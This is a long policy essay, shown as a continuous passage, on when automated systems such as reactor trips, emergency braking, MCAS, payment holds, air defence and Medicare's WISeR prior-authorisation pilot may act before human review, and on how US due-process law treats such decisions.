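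The calculation leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions and the risk of harsher measures, such as CMS withholding payments, demanding an improvement plan or removing a vendor from the pilot. A clinician also has to sign each refusal. But these measures deter a vendor only if CMS detects the wrong refusals, and appeals won't reveal wrong refusals that patients accept.

EFF reports that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Those numbers are consistent with both excessive refusals and a programme that deliberately targets treatments doctors overuse. The records don't establish that any vendor refused treatments for money.

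### CMS's answer and the pilot's present state

CMS says that clinicians decide every refusal, that it audits vendors, and that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. The pilot also excludes emergency care and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs WISeR, told reporters in an article carried by CBS News that the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". In the Senate, the Republican Mike Crapo defended the pilot, arguing that Medicare rewards doctors for the volume of treatment rather than its value, according to Healthcare Dive.

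Health economists write in The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* that WISeR could save money and steer some patients away from unnecessary treatment, but they want close monitoring for harm.

CMS has since conceded part of the criticism. According to ExecutiveGov's *Brandt*, its deputy administrator, Kimberly Brandt, said in October 2026 that "there are a lot of things about WISeR that are not working". The lessons she presented included continuous oversight of the technology and attention to feedback from clinics. Within WISeR's first three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for explanations or improvement plans, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

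WISeR was still running in November 2026. An attempt to repeal it failed on 16 July, when the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). TechTarget reports, based on the documents EFF obtained, that CMS still plans to add treatments, although Sutton said in June that the agency was not considering changes to the list. A planning document from June 2025 mentions air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. An unanswered request for one of these would do much more harm than one for most of the treatments now on the list.

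### How to find the hidden errors

An organisation can estimate both kinds of error by drawing random samples of its approvals and refusals and having independent experts decide those cases again. The experts should not know the original outcome, which could influence them, and should be able to ask the clinic for missing records. Suppose a vendor decides 10,000 requests and approves 84%, the final rate reported for Texas. The audit results below are invented.

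| | Approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 8,400 | 1,600 |
| Cases in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions in the sample | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated share wrong | 5% | 15% |
| 95% interval | 3% to 9% | 11% to 21% |
| Estimated number wrong | 420 | 240 |

The overall error rate of 6.6% does not show that a refusal is three times as likely to be wrong as an approval, or that there are more wrong approvals than wrong refusals in total. If one in ten of the wrongly refused patients appealed and won, the appeals would reveal 24 of the 660 errors. Sampling refusals and approvals separately also matters, because a single random sample of 400 decisions would contain only about 64 refusals, too few for a precise estimate.

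Small groups need separate samples for the same reason. If a treatment accounts for 2% of refusals, a sample of 200 refusals will include about four for that treatment. Checking 100 refusals for each of WISeR's 13 treatments would mean reviewing 1,300 cases. At half an hour each, that would take 650 hours, or about four months for one full-time reviewer. This is a modest effort given that two vendors refused 20,000 requests in three months. The auditor could also divide the sample by vendor, or by how the clinic sent the request, but that would take more time.

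CMS says it already audits whether vendors' decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules. The legislators asked when it would publish the first audit and which results would lead it to remove a vendor. They also asked for the share of refusals that people appealed and the share that vendors then overturned. Those rates would supply the denominators missing from the legislators' letter, but they can't replace a random sample because they still depend on who appeals.

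Waiting time should be measured differently, from the first request through every resubmission until the clinic can use the approval or the patient gives up. In the invented case above, the wait would be 20 days instead of three. Published figures should include the 90th and 99th percentiles and the number of requests still open after, say, two weeks and a month. The 83-day request would then have appeared in a report after the first two weeks. Requests that the vendor dismissed or approved by default should be counted separately, so that nobody mistakes them for decisions on the merits.

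An audit of files can show whether a refusal followed the coverage rules, but not whether the treatment would have helped. To learn that, CMS could approve a random share of the borderline requests it would otherwise refuse, then compare how the approved and refused patients fare. This would cost money and expose some people to procedures they may not need, though before 2026 traditional Medicare would normally have paid for them without requiring prior approval. Researchers could also extend Neprash and Barnett's comparison from the number of treatments to later surgery, hospital visits and painkiller use. If these rose in the six states and not elsewhere, some of the missing care was probably necessary.

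## Where do machines already act before review, and what justifies it?

Physical safety offers the clearest cases of machines that act before anyone reviews the decision, and some of the best records of how often they are wrong, because engineers can check afterwards whether the action was necessary. After an automatic shutdown at a power station, they compare the sensor readings with the actual state of the plant and can usually tell within hours whether it was a false alarm. An insurer, by contrast, rarely learns whether a treatment it refused would have helped.

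### Reactor shutdown

A reactor protection system stops the nuclear chain reaction when a measurement passes a fixed limit. In a boiling water reactor, the triggers include power that rises too high or too fast, too little water in the reactor vessel, too much pressure, and the closure of the valves that lead to the turbine (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*). Any of them sends the control rods, which absorb neutrons, fully into the core within seconds. Nobody has to approve the shutdown, and the system doesn't diagnose the fault.

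A common design has four sensors for each quantity, two in each of two channels. A channel trips when either of its sensors detects a problem, and the reactor shuts down when both channels have tripped. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real faults, gives a false alarm in 1% of checks, and fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Misses a real fault | Shuts down for nothing |
|---|---|---|
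| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two pairs, one sensor from each pair is enough | 0.02% | 0.04% |

A bank that adjusts its fraud threshold can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The four-sensor arrangement reduces both, but only if the sensors fail independently. Lochbaum describes how a maintenance mistake at the Salem plant in New Jersey glued the protection system's relays in place, so extra sensors would not have helped. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the system sent the signal correctly but the rods didn't respond properly, and the shutdown took four attempts over nearly 15 minutes.

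Most failures make a sensor behave as if it had detected a fault. This is safe, but it leaves one channel tripped, so any alarm in the other channel stops the reactor. In the example, the chance of a needless shutdown rises from 0.04% to about 2%.

Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, examined 96 US reactor shutdowns that a better design or procedure might have prevented, out of 383 between January 2007 and July 2012. The protection system had caused 16 of the 96, mostly during maintenance or testing, and in five cases one channel had already tripped without anyone noticing. Tests reveal sensors that would miss a real fault, but they also cause false alarms. Quinn and colleagues therefore suggest testing less often where a risk analysis supports it, and adding an indicator that shows when one channel has tripped.

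A shutdown takes a reactor out of service for about two days, so the 16 false alarms led to the loss of roughly 32 days of one reactor's output over five and a half years, in a country with about 100 reactors. The total may be higher, because the count leaves out the 287 shutdowns that didn't meet the selection criteria. The harm is also greater if many reactors disconnect during the same grid disturbance, since the lost power can make the disturbance worse. For that situation, Quinn and colleagues recommend designs that reduce power quickly without shutting the reactor down.

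Even so, a needless shutdown does far less harm than a missed fault, which is the main reason to let the machine act first. A reactor remains dangerous after shutdown because its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. After the earthquake in March 2011, the operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically as intended, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three melted down.

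### Thirty minutes to think

Britain's nuclear regulator also sets a time limit for people, but it is the minimum time operators should have before they need to act. According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, safety systems should start automatically if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes. The plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes without any action from its operators. The company that runs the plant has to show this in its safety case, the document in which it argues that the plant is safe.

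The 30 minutes start when the plant alerts the operators. Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault, and the operators need 20 minutes to diagnose it and ten minutes to start a pump. They would probably finish at minute 31. But in its safety case, the company can't count on any operator action before minute 31, so it has to assume the pump starts at minute 41. If the pump has to run by minute 50, that leaves nine minutes to spare. If it has to run by minute 35, the company must normally automate the pump or change the design. If the diagnosis alone takes 45 minutes, the company can't count on any action before minute 46.

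The figure is a design principle, and ONR states that it does not come from an analysis of how long operators need. It rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. The automatic action gives them time to understand it and make the later decisions carefully.

The rule also lets operators start a safety system before the automatic signal arrives and step in if the system fails, but they must not be able to switch it off while it is responding correctly. This makes sense when acting unnecessarily does little harm and failing to act could do a great deal.

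ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm may only need to stop the crane, and a company can argue that this takes far less than half an hour. International guidance suggests a longer minimum of 60 minutes for work outside the control room.

In the United States, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set out how to decide which actions a plant could leave to its operators and which it had to automate. The current edition, from the American Nuclear Society (2024), covers how to calculate and validate the time that manual actions need. This method relies more on evidence about the particular task than a fixed half hour does.

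The argument for automation has limits even here. In 1982, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied whether to require more of it. According to its *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early phase and once in 1,000 later. It estimated the total cost at $72 million, but warned that a more detailed analysis could change its estimate of the benefit per dollar by a factor of ten to 100. In 2000, it closed the issue without a new requirement because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

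### Emergency braking

Drivers have much less time than reactor operators. A car that brakes with deceleration a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so to avoid a stationary vehicle it has to start braking

v/(2a) seconds

before it would otherwise hit it. At 100 km/h (62 mph), with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, about what a car can manage on a dry road, this is 1.7 seconds. If braking starts half a second late, the car hits the obstacle at about 54 km/h, and if it starts a full second late, at 76 km/h. A person who had to confirm the system's decision would use up most of the time in which braking could prevent the crash. The systems therefore warn the driver and brake if the driver doesn't.

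Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49.1%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, according to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government. The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. The reduction grew from 44% to 53% as the technology improved. The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only 8.5%.

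MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* gives similar figures, with a rise from 46% to 52% and a 9% reduction for pedestrians and cyclists. It used the same vehicle data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The PARTS data showed which vehicles had the system but not whether it was switched on. If some drivers had turned it off, the figures understate how many crashes the system prevents when it is on. But the study counted crashes in which the equipped vehicle struck the one ahead, so it left out any in which the equipped vehicle braked for no reason and was hit from behind.

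The US safety standard for automatic emergency braking has two tests for false positives, according to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover unsafe pavement (as defined in the eCFR, the online federal regulations). In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles outside its path. In both, the system may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration.

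These tests rule out two known kinds of false alarm, but they don't show how often a car brakes unnecessarily in a year of ordinary driving. Truck drivers have reported false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The magazine also reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in May 2023, after 18 complaints, into certain Freightliner trucks, some of which had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation is still open. Calculating a rate from these complaints would require the number of miles driven and the number of unreported incidents.

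False braking has become part of a dispute over how strict the standard should be. NHTSA's May 2024 rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness (National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The carmakers' trade association asked the agency to reconsider. In November 2024, the agency clarified the warning signals and corrected one test, but denied the other requests (Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024)). The association sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold for most of the time since.

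The association argues that cars built to this standard would brake unpredictably, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. Carmakers have a financial interest in a weaker rule, but the braking formula gives their argument some support. At 31 mph, the system can wait until 0.9 seconds before impact, while at 62 mph it must start braking 1.7 seconds before. More drivers will still be about to brake or steer away at 1.7 seconds, so more of its interventions will be unnecessary.

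On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in the agency's preliminary tests, current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. The agency had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Twenty carmakers had already fitted automatic braking to at least 95% of their new vehicles by the end of 2023, so the proposal would leave it on the road but postpone the requirement that it work at higher speeds and in the dark.

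### What MCAS lacked

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acted without the pilots' approval. It pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. In October 2018, on Lion Air Flight 610, a faulty sensor showed an angle about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots corrected it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault. The two crashes killed 346 people.

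| Condition | Reactor shutdown | Emergency braking | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | A few physical limits | An imminent collision | A steep angle in manual flight with the flaps up |
| Safe state to move to | Shut down and cooled | Slower or stopped, with some risk from behind | None, if the reading was wrong |
| Redundant sensors | Four per quantity | Often a camera and radar, though US rules don't require both | Two on the aircraft, but MCAS used one at a time |
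| Evidence on false positives | Reported shutdowns with investigated causes | Two staged tests and drivers' complaints | An assumption that pilots would correct them |

A narrow trigger was not enough to make MCAS safe, because the system relied on a single sensor to detect it. More importantly, MCAS had no safe state to move to. A reactor that shuts down unnecessarily is still safe, but an aircraft that repeatedly lowers its nose unnecessarily gets closer to the ground. Emergency braking lies between the two, since an unnecessary stop is harmless on an empty road but dangerous on a busy motorway.

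MCAS also started again after each correction by the pilots, so one bad reading led to a long series of wrong actions, and the pilots had to keep responding while they tried to understand the problem. A reactor's protection system, by contrast, inserts the control rods once, and they stay in while people work out what happened.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with such a fault. The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance was based on the assumption that they would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. ONR's rule is based on the opposite assumption, that people who face a sudden fault will not respond well at first. The Ethiopian pilots did cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, but under the conditions the fault had created, they were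 flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand.

The redesigned MCAS software, which the US aviation regulator approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree substantially. It also acts only once for each steep climb, and never more strongly than the pilots can counter. When sensors fail, MCAS now stays off while a reactor moves towards shutdown, because each design defaults to whatever does less harm if the sensors are wrong.

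### Holding a suspicious payment

Unlike a reactor fault, a thief adapts to the protection system. If a bank takes an hour to review large transfers, a thief who knows this can move the money in smaller amounts or at night, when fewer reviewers are working.

Instant transfers in euros must finish within ten seconds, which makes it hard to review a payment in time, but some checks can be done beforehand. The EU regulation on instant payments requires banks to check at least once a day whether any of their customers are under EU sanctions, instead of checking during each transfer. Banks can't do every fraud check in advance, because a payment may look suspicious only once the customer has entered the amount and the recipient. The bank then has to refuse the transfer or let it through within the time limit.

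Since October 2024, British law has also let a bank delay an outgoing payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived its customer. The bank can keep the money from reaching a possible thief until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, but it may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide whether to pay. It normally has to tell the customer why it has delayed the payment, and it must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer.

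British rules also require banks to reimburse most people tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. A bank that misses a fraud may therefore lose thousands of pounds, while one that wrongly delays a payment owes some interest and perhaps a late fee. This difference is a reason to expect banks to hold too many payments, because a delay can cause customers losses that the interest doesn't cover.

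The evidence on wrongly blocked customers is weak. In a 2017 paper on false positives in fraud prediction, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues cite estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. These are rough figures for card payments, and they predate the current rules on instant transfers. The paper's own test, on 1.85 million card transactions, is more informative. Giving a model more information about each customer's past behaviour reduced false positives by 54%, so many of the wrong blocks were due to a poor model rather than a lack of time for human review.

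A bank can learn more from a hold than from a refusal because it speaks to the customer before the payment is completed or cancelled. It could publish the share of held payments it later released. But a release doesn't prove that the payment was legitimate, since fraudsters often coach their victims to insist that nothing is wrong. The bank would also need to count how many released payments customers later reported as fraud.

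Payment companies also rely on escalation. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, the executives say a case goes to an employee when the amount is large, the activity is unfamiliar or the information conflicts. They give no error rates, and their companies sell payment technology, so the interviews show how the industry wants to divide the work but not how well this works.

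### Patriot and the limits of supervision

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies approaching objects and can launch missiles at them automatically or after an operator approves. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

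Human authorisation of the launch did not prevent the Tornado's loss. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider view of the airspace. The crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. They could see the machine's classification but had little independent evidence to check it against.

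Accounts differ on how long the crew had. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If the ministry is right, the lack of time mattered less than the lack of information.

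Friendly aircraft were also far more common than enemy missiles. In a 2005 review, the US Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the first 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The board noted that several batteries could observe each flight, which gave the system millions of chances to make a rare mistake. It recommended more operator involvement.

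US policy nevertheless lets such systems act without approval for each shot. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. The directive exempts from these reviews defences that select and engage objects, not people, to protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise these defences and be able to stop them.

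This exemption partly resembles a reactor's protection system, since its purpose is narrow and the incoming missile sets the time limit. But an interceptor can't be called back, so there is no safe state to move to if the target turns out to be friendly. People can reduce that danger by setting up separate flight corridors and reliable identification signals before an attack, much as banks check sanctions lists before a payment.

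ARI argues that the directive's wording is too loose because it doesn't say how much judgment is appropriate, so an operator who has only glanced at a recommendation might satisfy it. ARI accepts that some defences, such as systems that protect vehicles from rockets within milliseconds, can't wait for human review.

### Is a person too slow to defend a computer network?

Cyber defence currently provides the strongest support for the argument that a system must act before review because its opponent is fast. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. According to the tracker, that average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. Software can now propose repairs for the flaws it finds, but if a person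 has to approve each repair and attackers need only hours, the approval may come after the attack.

The piece also turns the problem that Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* into a dilemma. A reviewer can verify the machine's result only by repeating its analysis, which loses the speed that was the reason for using the machine. When review has become a formality, it adds delay without protection. The organisation should then either make the system slow or narrow enough for a person to really check it, or admit that the machine is making the decision and design the controls for that.

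A quick check can still catch obvious mistakes, as the piece acknowledges, so the dilemma is not complete. But the recommendation to admit when a machine is in charge is sound, because it directs attention to the people who tested the system and set its limits. A person who had no real chance to detect an error shouldn't take all the blame for it.

The author starts with cyber defence partly because a mistake there is less likely to kill someone, and describes both full autonomy and full human control as unserious answers.

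### What a rival's speed does and doesn't justify

The argument is right that slow review can let an opponent win. If an intruder needs 10 minutes to copy a database and a reviewer needs 20 to approve disconnecting it, the approval comes too late to prevent the copying. In the comparison of harms for a single case, a faster opponent increases the harm from each hour of waiting, so the longest wait worth accepting is shorter.

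A faster opponent does not make the proposed action more likely to be right. If thieves learn to empty accounts twice as quickly, a bank has more reason to hold payments at once, but just as many of the customers it suspects are honest. In air defence, the speed of enemy missiles means a battery has to decide quickly, but it has no bearing on whether a given object is a missile.

An opponent who knows what triggers an automatic response can trigger it on purpose, which makes the response less likely to be right. Suppose a company's software disconnects a computer whenever it detects signs of an intrusion, and 50 of its 1,000 alarms a year are false. If an attacker imitates those signs on 200 healthy computers, 250 of 1,200 alarms are false, and the share of false alarms rises from 5% to 21%. The software then disrupts the company's work by disconnecting those healthy computers. In war, decoys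 can have a similar effect by drawing fire or using up interceptors.

This weakens the comparison with reactors. A false-positive rate measured in tests is useful only if later cases resemble the tested ones, and an opponent has a reason to make them differ. When alarms increase, a network operator also has to consider that someone is producing them, while a reactor operator can assume that they have physical causes. Organisations that face an opponent therefore have to keep measuring their systems' error rates, and they need a way to switch to a slower mode when false alarms suddenly increase.

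Whether speed justifies skipping review also depends on who set the time limit. An incoming missile can justify it because the defender doesn't control the pace. A commander's wish to strike more targets per day is a much weaker reason, since the commander could usually slow down. The Cipher Brief cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of targets. According to that reporting, officers worked under pressure to strike quickly and approved targets that they couldn't properly check.

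Finally, claims about a rival can be wrong. The Cipher Brief warns that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed. If two countries each remove human review because they expect the other to do so, both end up with systems that can respond to a false alarm within seconds. One side's mistaken action would look like a real attack to the other.

### Reversible actions first

The Cipher Brief proposes separating reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from those that spread. A program that repairs a flaw in an isolated system could act alone, while a lethal strike would need different rules. The proposal works best when an organisation can divide a response into steps. For example, software can disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, and an administrator can decide later whether to erase it. Similarly, a bank can hold a transfer while an employee reviews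 it.

The division is harder to apply when undoing the action doesn't undo its effects, as with a benefit restored too late. An administrator can reconnect a hospital's computer in seconds, but doctors may have needed its records in the meantime. Automatic disconnection could therefore be appropriate for an office printer but not for a machine in intensive care. The hospital would have to classify its equipment before an attack, when staff have time to consult the doctors.

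In some conflicts, no reversible action is available. An air-defence crew can radio a warning to a slowly approaching aircraft, but it has no equivalent option against a missile seconds from impact. The case for acting before review must then rest on the other conditions, such as a narrow trigger, independent sensors and a low false-alarm rate in realistic tests.

### Should the law set a minimum decision time?

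ARI proposes a different safeguard, a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when there is no immediate time pressure. Defences against incoming projectiles would be exempt, and commanders could waive the minimum if an operation required it.

The figure comes from two kinds of research. Studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car suggest that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds. Research on identifying targets in combat found that people performed significantly worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. ARI places the minimum between these limits.

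Neither kind of study measures whether five seconds is enough to judge a target. A driver who takes the wheel has to see where the road goes, which is much simpler than deciding whether a ship is hostile. In the article's opening example, a naval officer receives a recommendation to attack a boat, with a confidence score of 94%. Even if that score is well calibrated, six such attacks in 100 would hit the wrong target. In five seconds, she could read the score and look at the image, but she could hardly find out whether the radio signal that the system relied on came from that boat.

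The Tornado case supports the same conclusion. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum might not have prevented the shootdown, and says only that such a rule could make a solution possible. If a trained crew failed with nearly ten seconds, as ARI believes, or with a minute, as the British inquiry found, five more seconds without better information would probably have changed little. Time pressure also makes operators more likely to defer to the machine, and they would still be under that pressure if they knew the launch would follow in five seconds.

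Critics of any minimum wait object that an opponent without one would act faster. ARI takes this seriously but replies that military networks already suffer delays, and that the exemptions cover the cases in which seconds matter most. The reply is convincing for the cases the rule covers, but if those attacks aren't urgent, five seconds may be too short. Waiting a minute would usually do little more harm and would let the officer call someone who can check the signal. A minimum based on how long a particular check takes, as in the newer American standard for nuclear operators, would be easier to defend than one figure for every target.

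A fixed minimum time has the practical advantage that an inspector can check it from the system's records, which show the time between a recommendation and a launch. Nobody can directly measure whether an operator exercised "appropriate" judgment. A five-second minimum could therefore help reveal attacks that no one had time to consider. Compliance would not prove that someone had considered an attack, because an operator can spend five seconds waiting for the button to become active.

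## When does the law let a decision take effect before a person reviews it?

Laws on benefits, credit and medical care specify what an organisation must do before a decision takes effect and what it may leave until afterwards. They rarely set a minimum decision time like the five seconds that ARI proposes for lethal force. American courts developed the best-known test for what must come first in the 1970s, in two cases about people who had lost their benefits.

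### A hearing before welfare stops

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law", and courts treat a benefit that someone is legally entitled to as property. The Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned how New York City ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible discussed it with them, then recommended to a supervisor that the payments end. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to look at the file, and could add a written statement.

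Three officials could therefore consider a case before the payments stopped. The Court ruled that this review was inadequate because the recipient could not speak to the official who made the decision or question opposing witnesses. The city also offered a full hearing later, with back pay for anyone who won, but the Court held that this came too late for people who might lose "the very means by which to live" while they waited.

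The city now had to give its reasons in advance and hold a hearing if the recipient wanted one. The official at the hearing had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. The recipient could bring a lawyer, and the official had to give reasons and rely only on the evidence from the hearing.

In the review before action discussed so far, a reviewer usually checks what is already in the file. At a hearing, the claimant can add what is missing, for example that all of a year's income came in the first six months.

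The city argued that stopping payments at once saved money because most people never challenged the decision. The US Supreme Court accepted that hearings would cost more and that the city would probably never recover what it overpaid before them, but suggested that the city hold them promptly. In the single-case formula, this means shortening the wait, W, instead of acting first. Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people money it had never owed them.

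### Three factors

Six years later, the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) reached the opposite result for disability benefits. Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons, and invited him to send more information. He disputed the finding in writing, but the agency confirmed it and the payments stopped. He could have asked for a hearing, but claimants typically waited more than a year after their payments stopped to get a decision.

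The Court allowed the government to stop the payments first. It based its decision on three factors, which American courts still use:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the public interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The Court reasoned that the private interest was smaller than in the welfare case because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. The risk of error was lower because the decision rested mainly on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing. Offering everyone a hearing would be expensive, partly because nearly all recipients would ask for one if doing so kept their payments going.

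The majority treated back pay as almost a full remedy. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the payments stopped, Eldridge's lender had foreclosed on his home and creditors had taken the furniture, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The majority and Brennan disagreed about K, the harm that no later correction repairs.

The majority also expected people in need to turn to other public assistance. This argument is weaker than it seems because, as the majority acknowledged in a footnote, the main federal welfare programme for disabled people used the same definition of disability. Someone the agency wrongly considered fit for work would usually be refused that help too, and would have to rely on food stamps and local welfare.

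Congress later gave recipients more than the Constitution required. Since 1983, people who lose disability benefits on medical grounds have been able to ask for payments to continue until a judge hears their case, though they may have to repay the money if the judge rules against them.

Neither ruling approved a cut-off that no person had considered. In Eldridge's case, a doctor and a trained evaluator at the state agency had assessed the file, and a federal examiner had checked their conclusion. The ruling therefore lets an agency postpone a hearing, but it gives much less support to an agency that also removes human judgment. Michigan's fraud software protected people far less, because it treated a failure to answer its questions as proof of fraud, even for people who had never seen the questions.

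### The factors applied to an automated cut-off

The three factors closely match the single-case formula. In the invented benefit case, they work out as follows.

| Factor | In the formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | harm of a wrong cut-off, K + hT | £10,200 |
| Risk of error, and value of the safeguard | share of cases in which review catches a mistake, p − e | 5% |
| Public interest | cost of review, plus overpayment during the wait, c + (1 − p)dW | £148 |

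Review prevents £510 of harm per case (5% of £10,200) and costs £148, so the agency should review before it stops the payments.

The same figures can be used to work out the most the agency should spend on a hearing. Suppose a hearing catches as many mistakes as the caseworker's review. If the agency can arrange one within ten days, overpayments cost £108, and the hearing is worthwhile if it costs less than £402. If arranging one takes 30 days, overpayments cost £324, and the limit falls to £186. Slow hearings are therefore harder to justify, but the agency controls how long they take to arrange.

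Courts don't do this calculation. The US Supreme Court gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the procedure. It also ruled that procedures should suit typical cases, "not the rare exceptions". That rule can work badly when software makes correlated errors.

In the earlier example, software was wrong in 6% of all cases, but in 60% of cases that involved irregular incomes. Suppose a wrong cut-off does £3,000 of harm and a review catches half of the mistakes. On average, reviewing a case before acting prevents £90 of harm and costs about £153, so the agency should act first. For people with irregular incomes, review prevents £900 of harm and costs £88. A court that considered only the overall average would approve a procedure that fails the people whose cases the software most often gets wrong. The agency could avoid this by reviewing only those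 people's cases before acting, if it knew who they were.

### When a hearing can wait

*Goldberg* itself lists situations in which the government may act first. One is the seizure of food unfit for people to eat, for which it cites the 1908 case *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago*. City inspectors wanted to destroy poultry in a warehouse because they believed it had gone bad, and the Supreme Court ruled that they did not need to hold a hearing first.

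Speed was justified because bad food could make many people ill, while the owner stood to lose only the value of the poultry. The owner could also sue for damages afterwards, and the officials then had to prove that the food had been unfit. Money could replace the poultry, so a wrong seizure was nearly reversible. Having to pay for its mistakes also gave the city a reason to be careful.

Urgency alone would not be enough to justify acting before a person reviews the case. A benefits agency loses money each day it waits to stop payments that aren't owed, but if it stops payments by mistake and the recipient is evicted, back pay won't reverse the eviction.

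### What automation does to these safeguards

Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems defeat safeguards designed for individual decisions. A hearing is useful only if the claimant knows what to dispute. Benefit systems in California and Texas had ended payments without warning, and other systems sent notices that barely explained the decision. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so even the agencies could not reconstruct how the software had reached a result.

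Hearing officers may also assume that the computer is right. Courts normally disqualify an officer who has a personal connection to a case, but not one who trusts software too much. Programmers can unintentionally change a rule when they translate it into code. A claimant may then prove that she meets the published rule without discovering that the software applied a different one.

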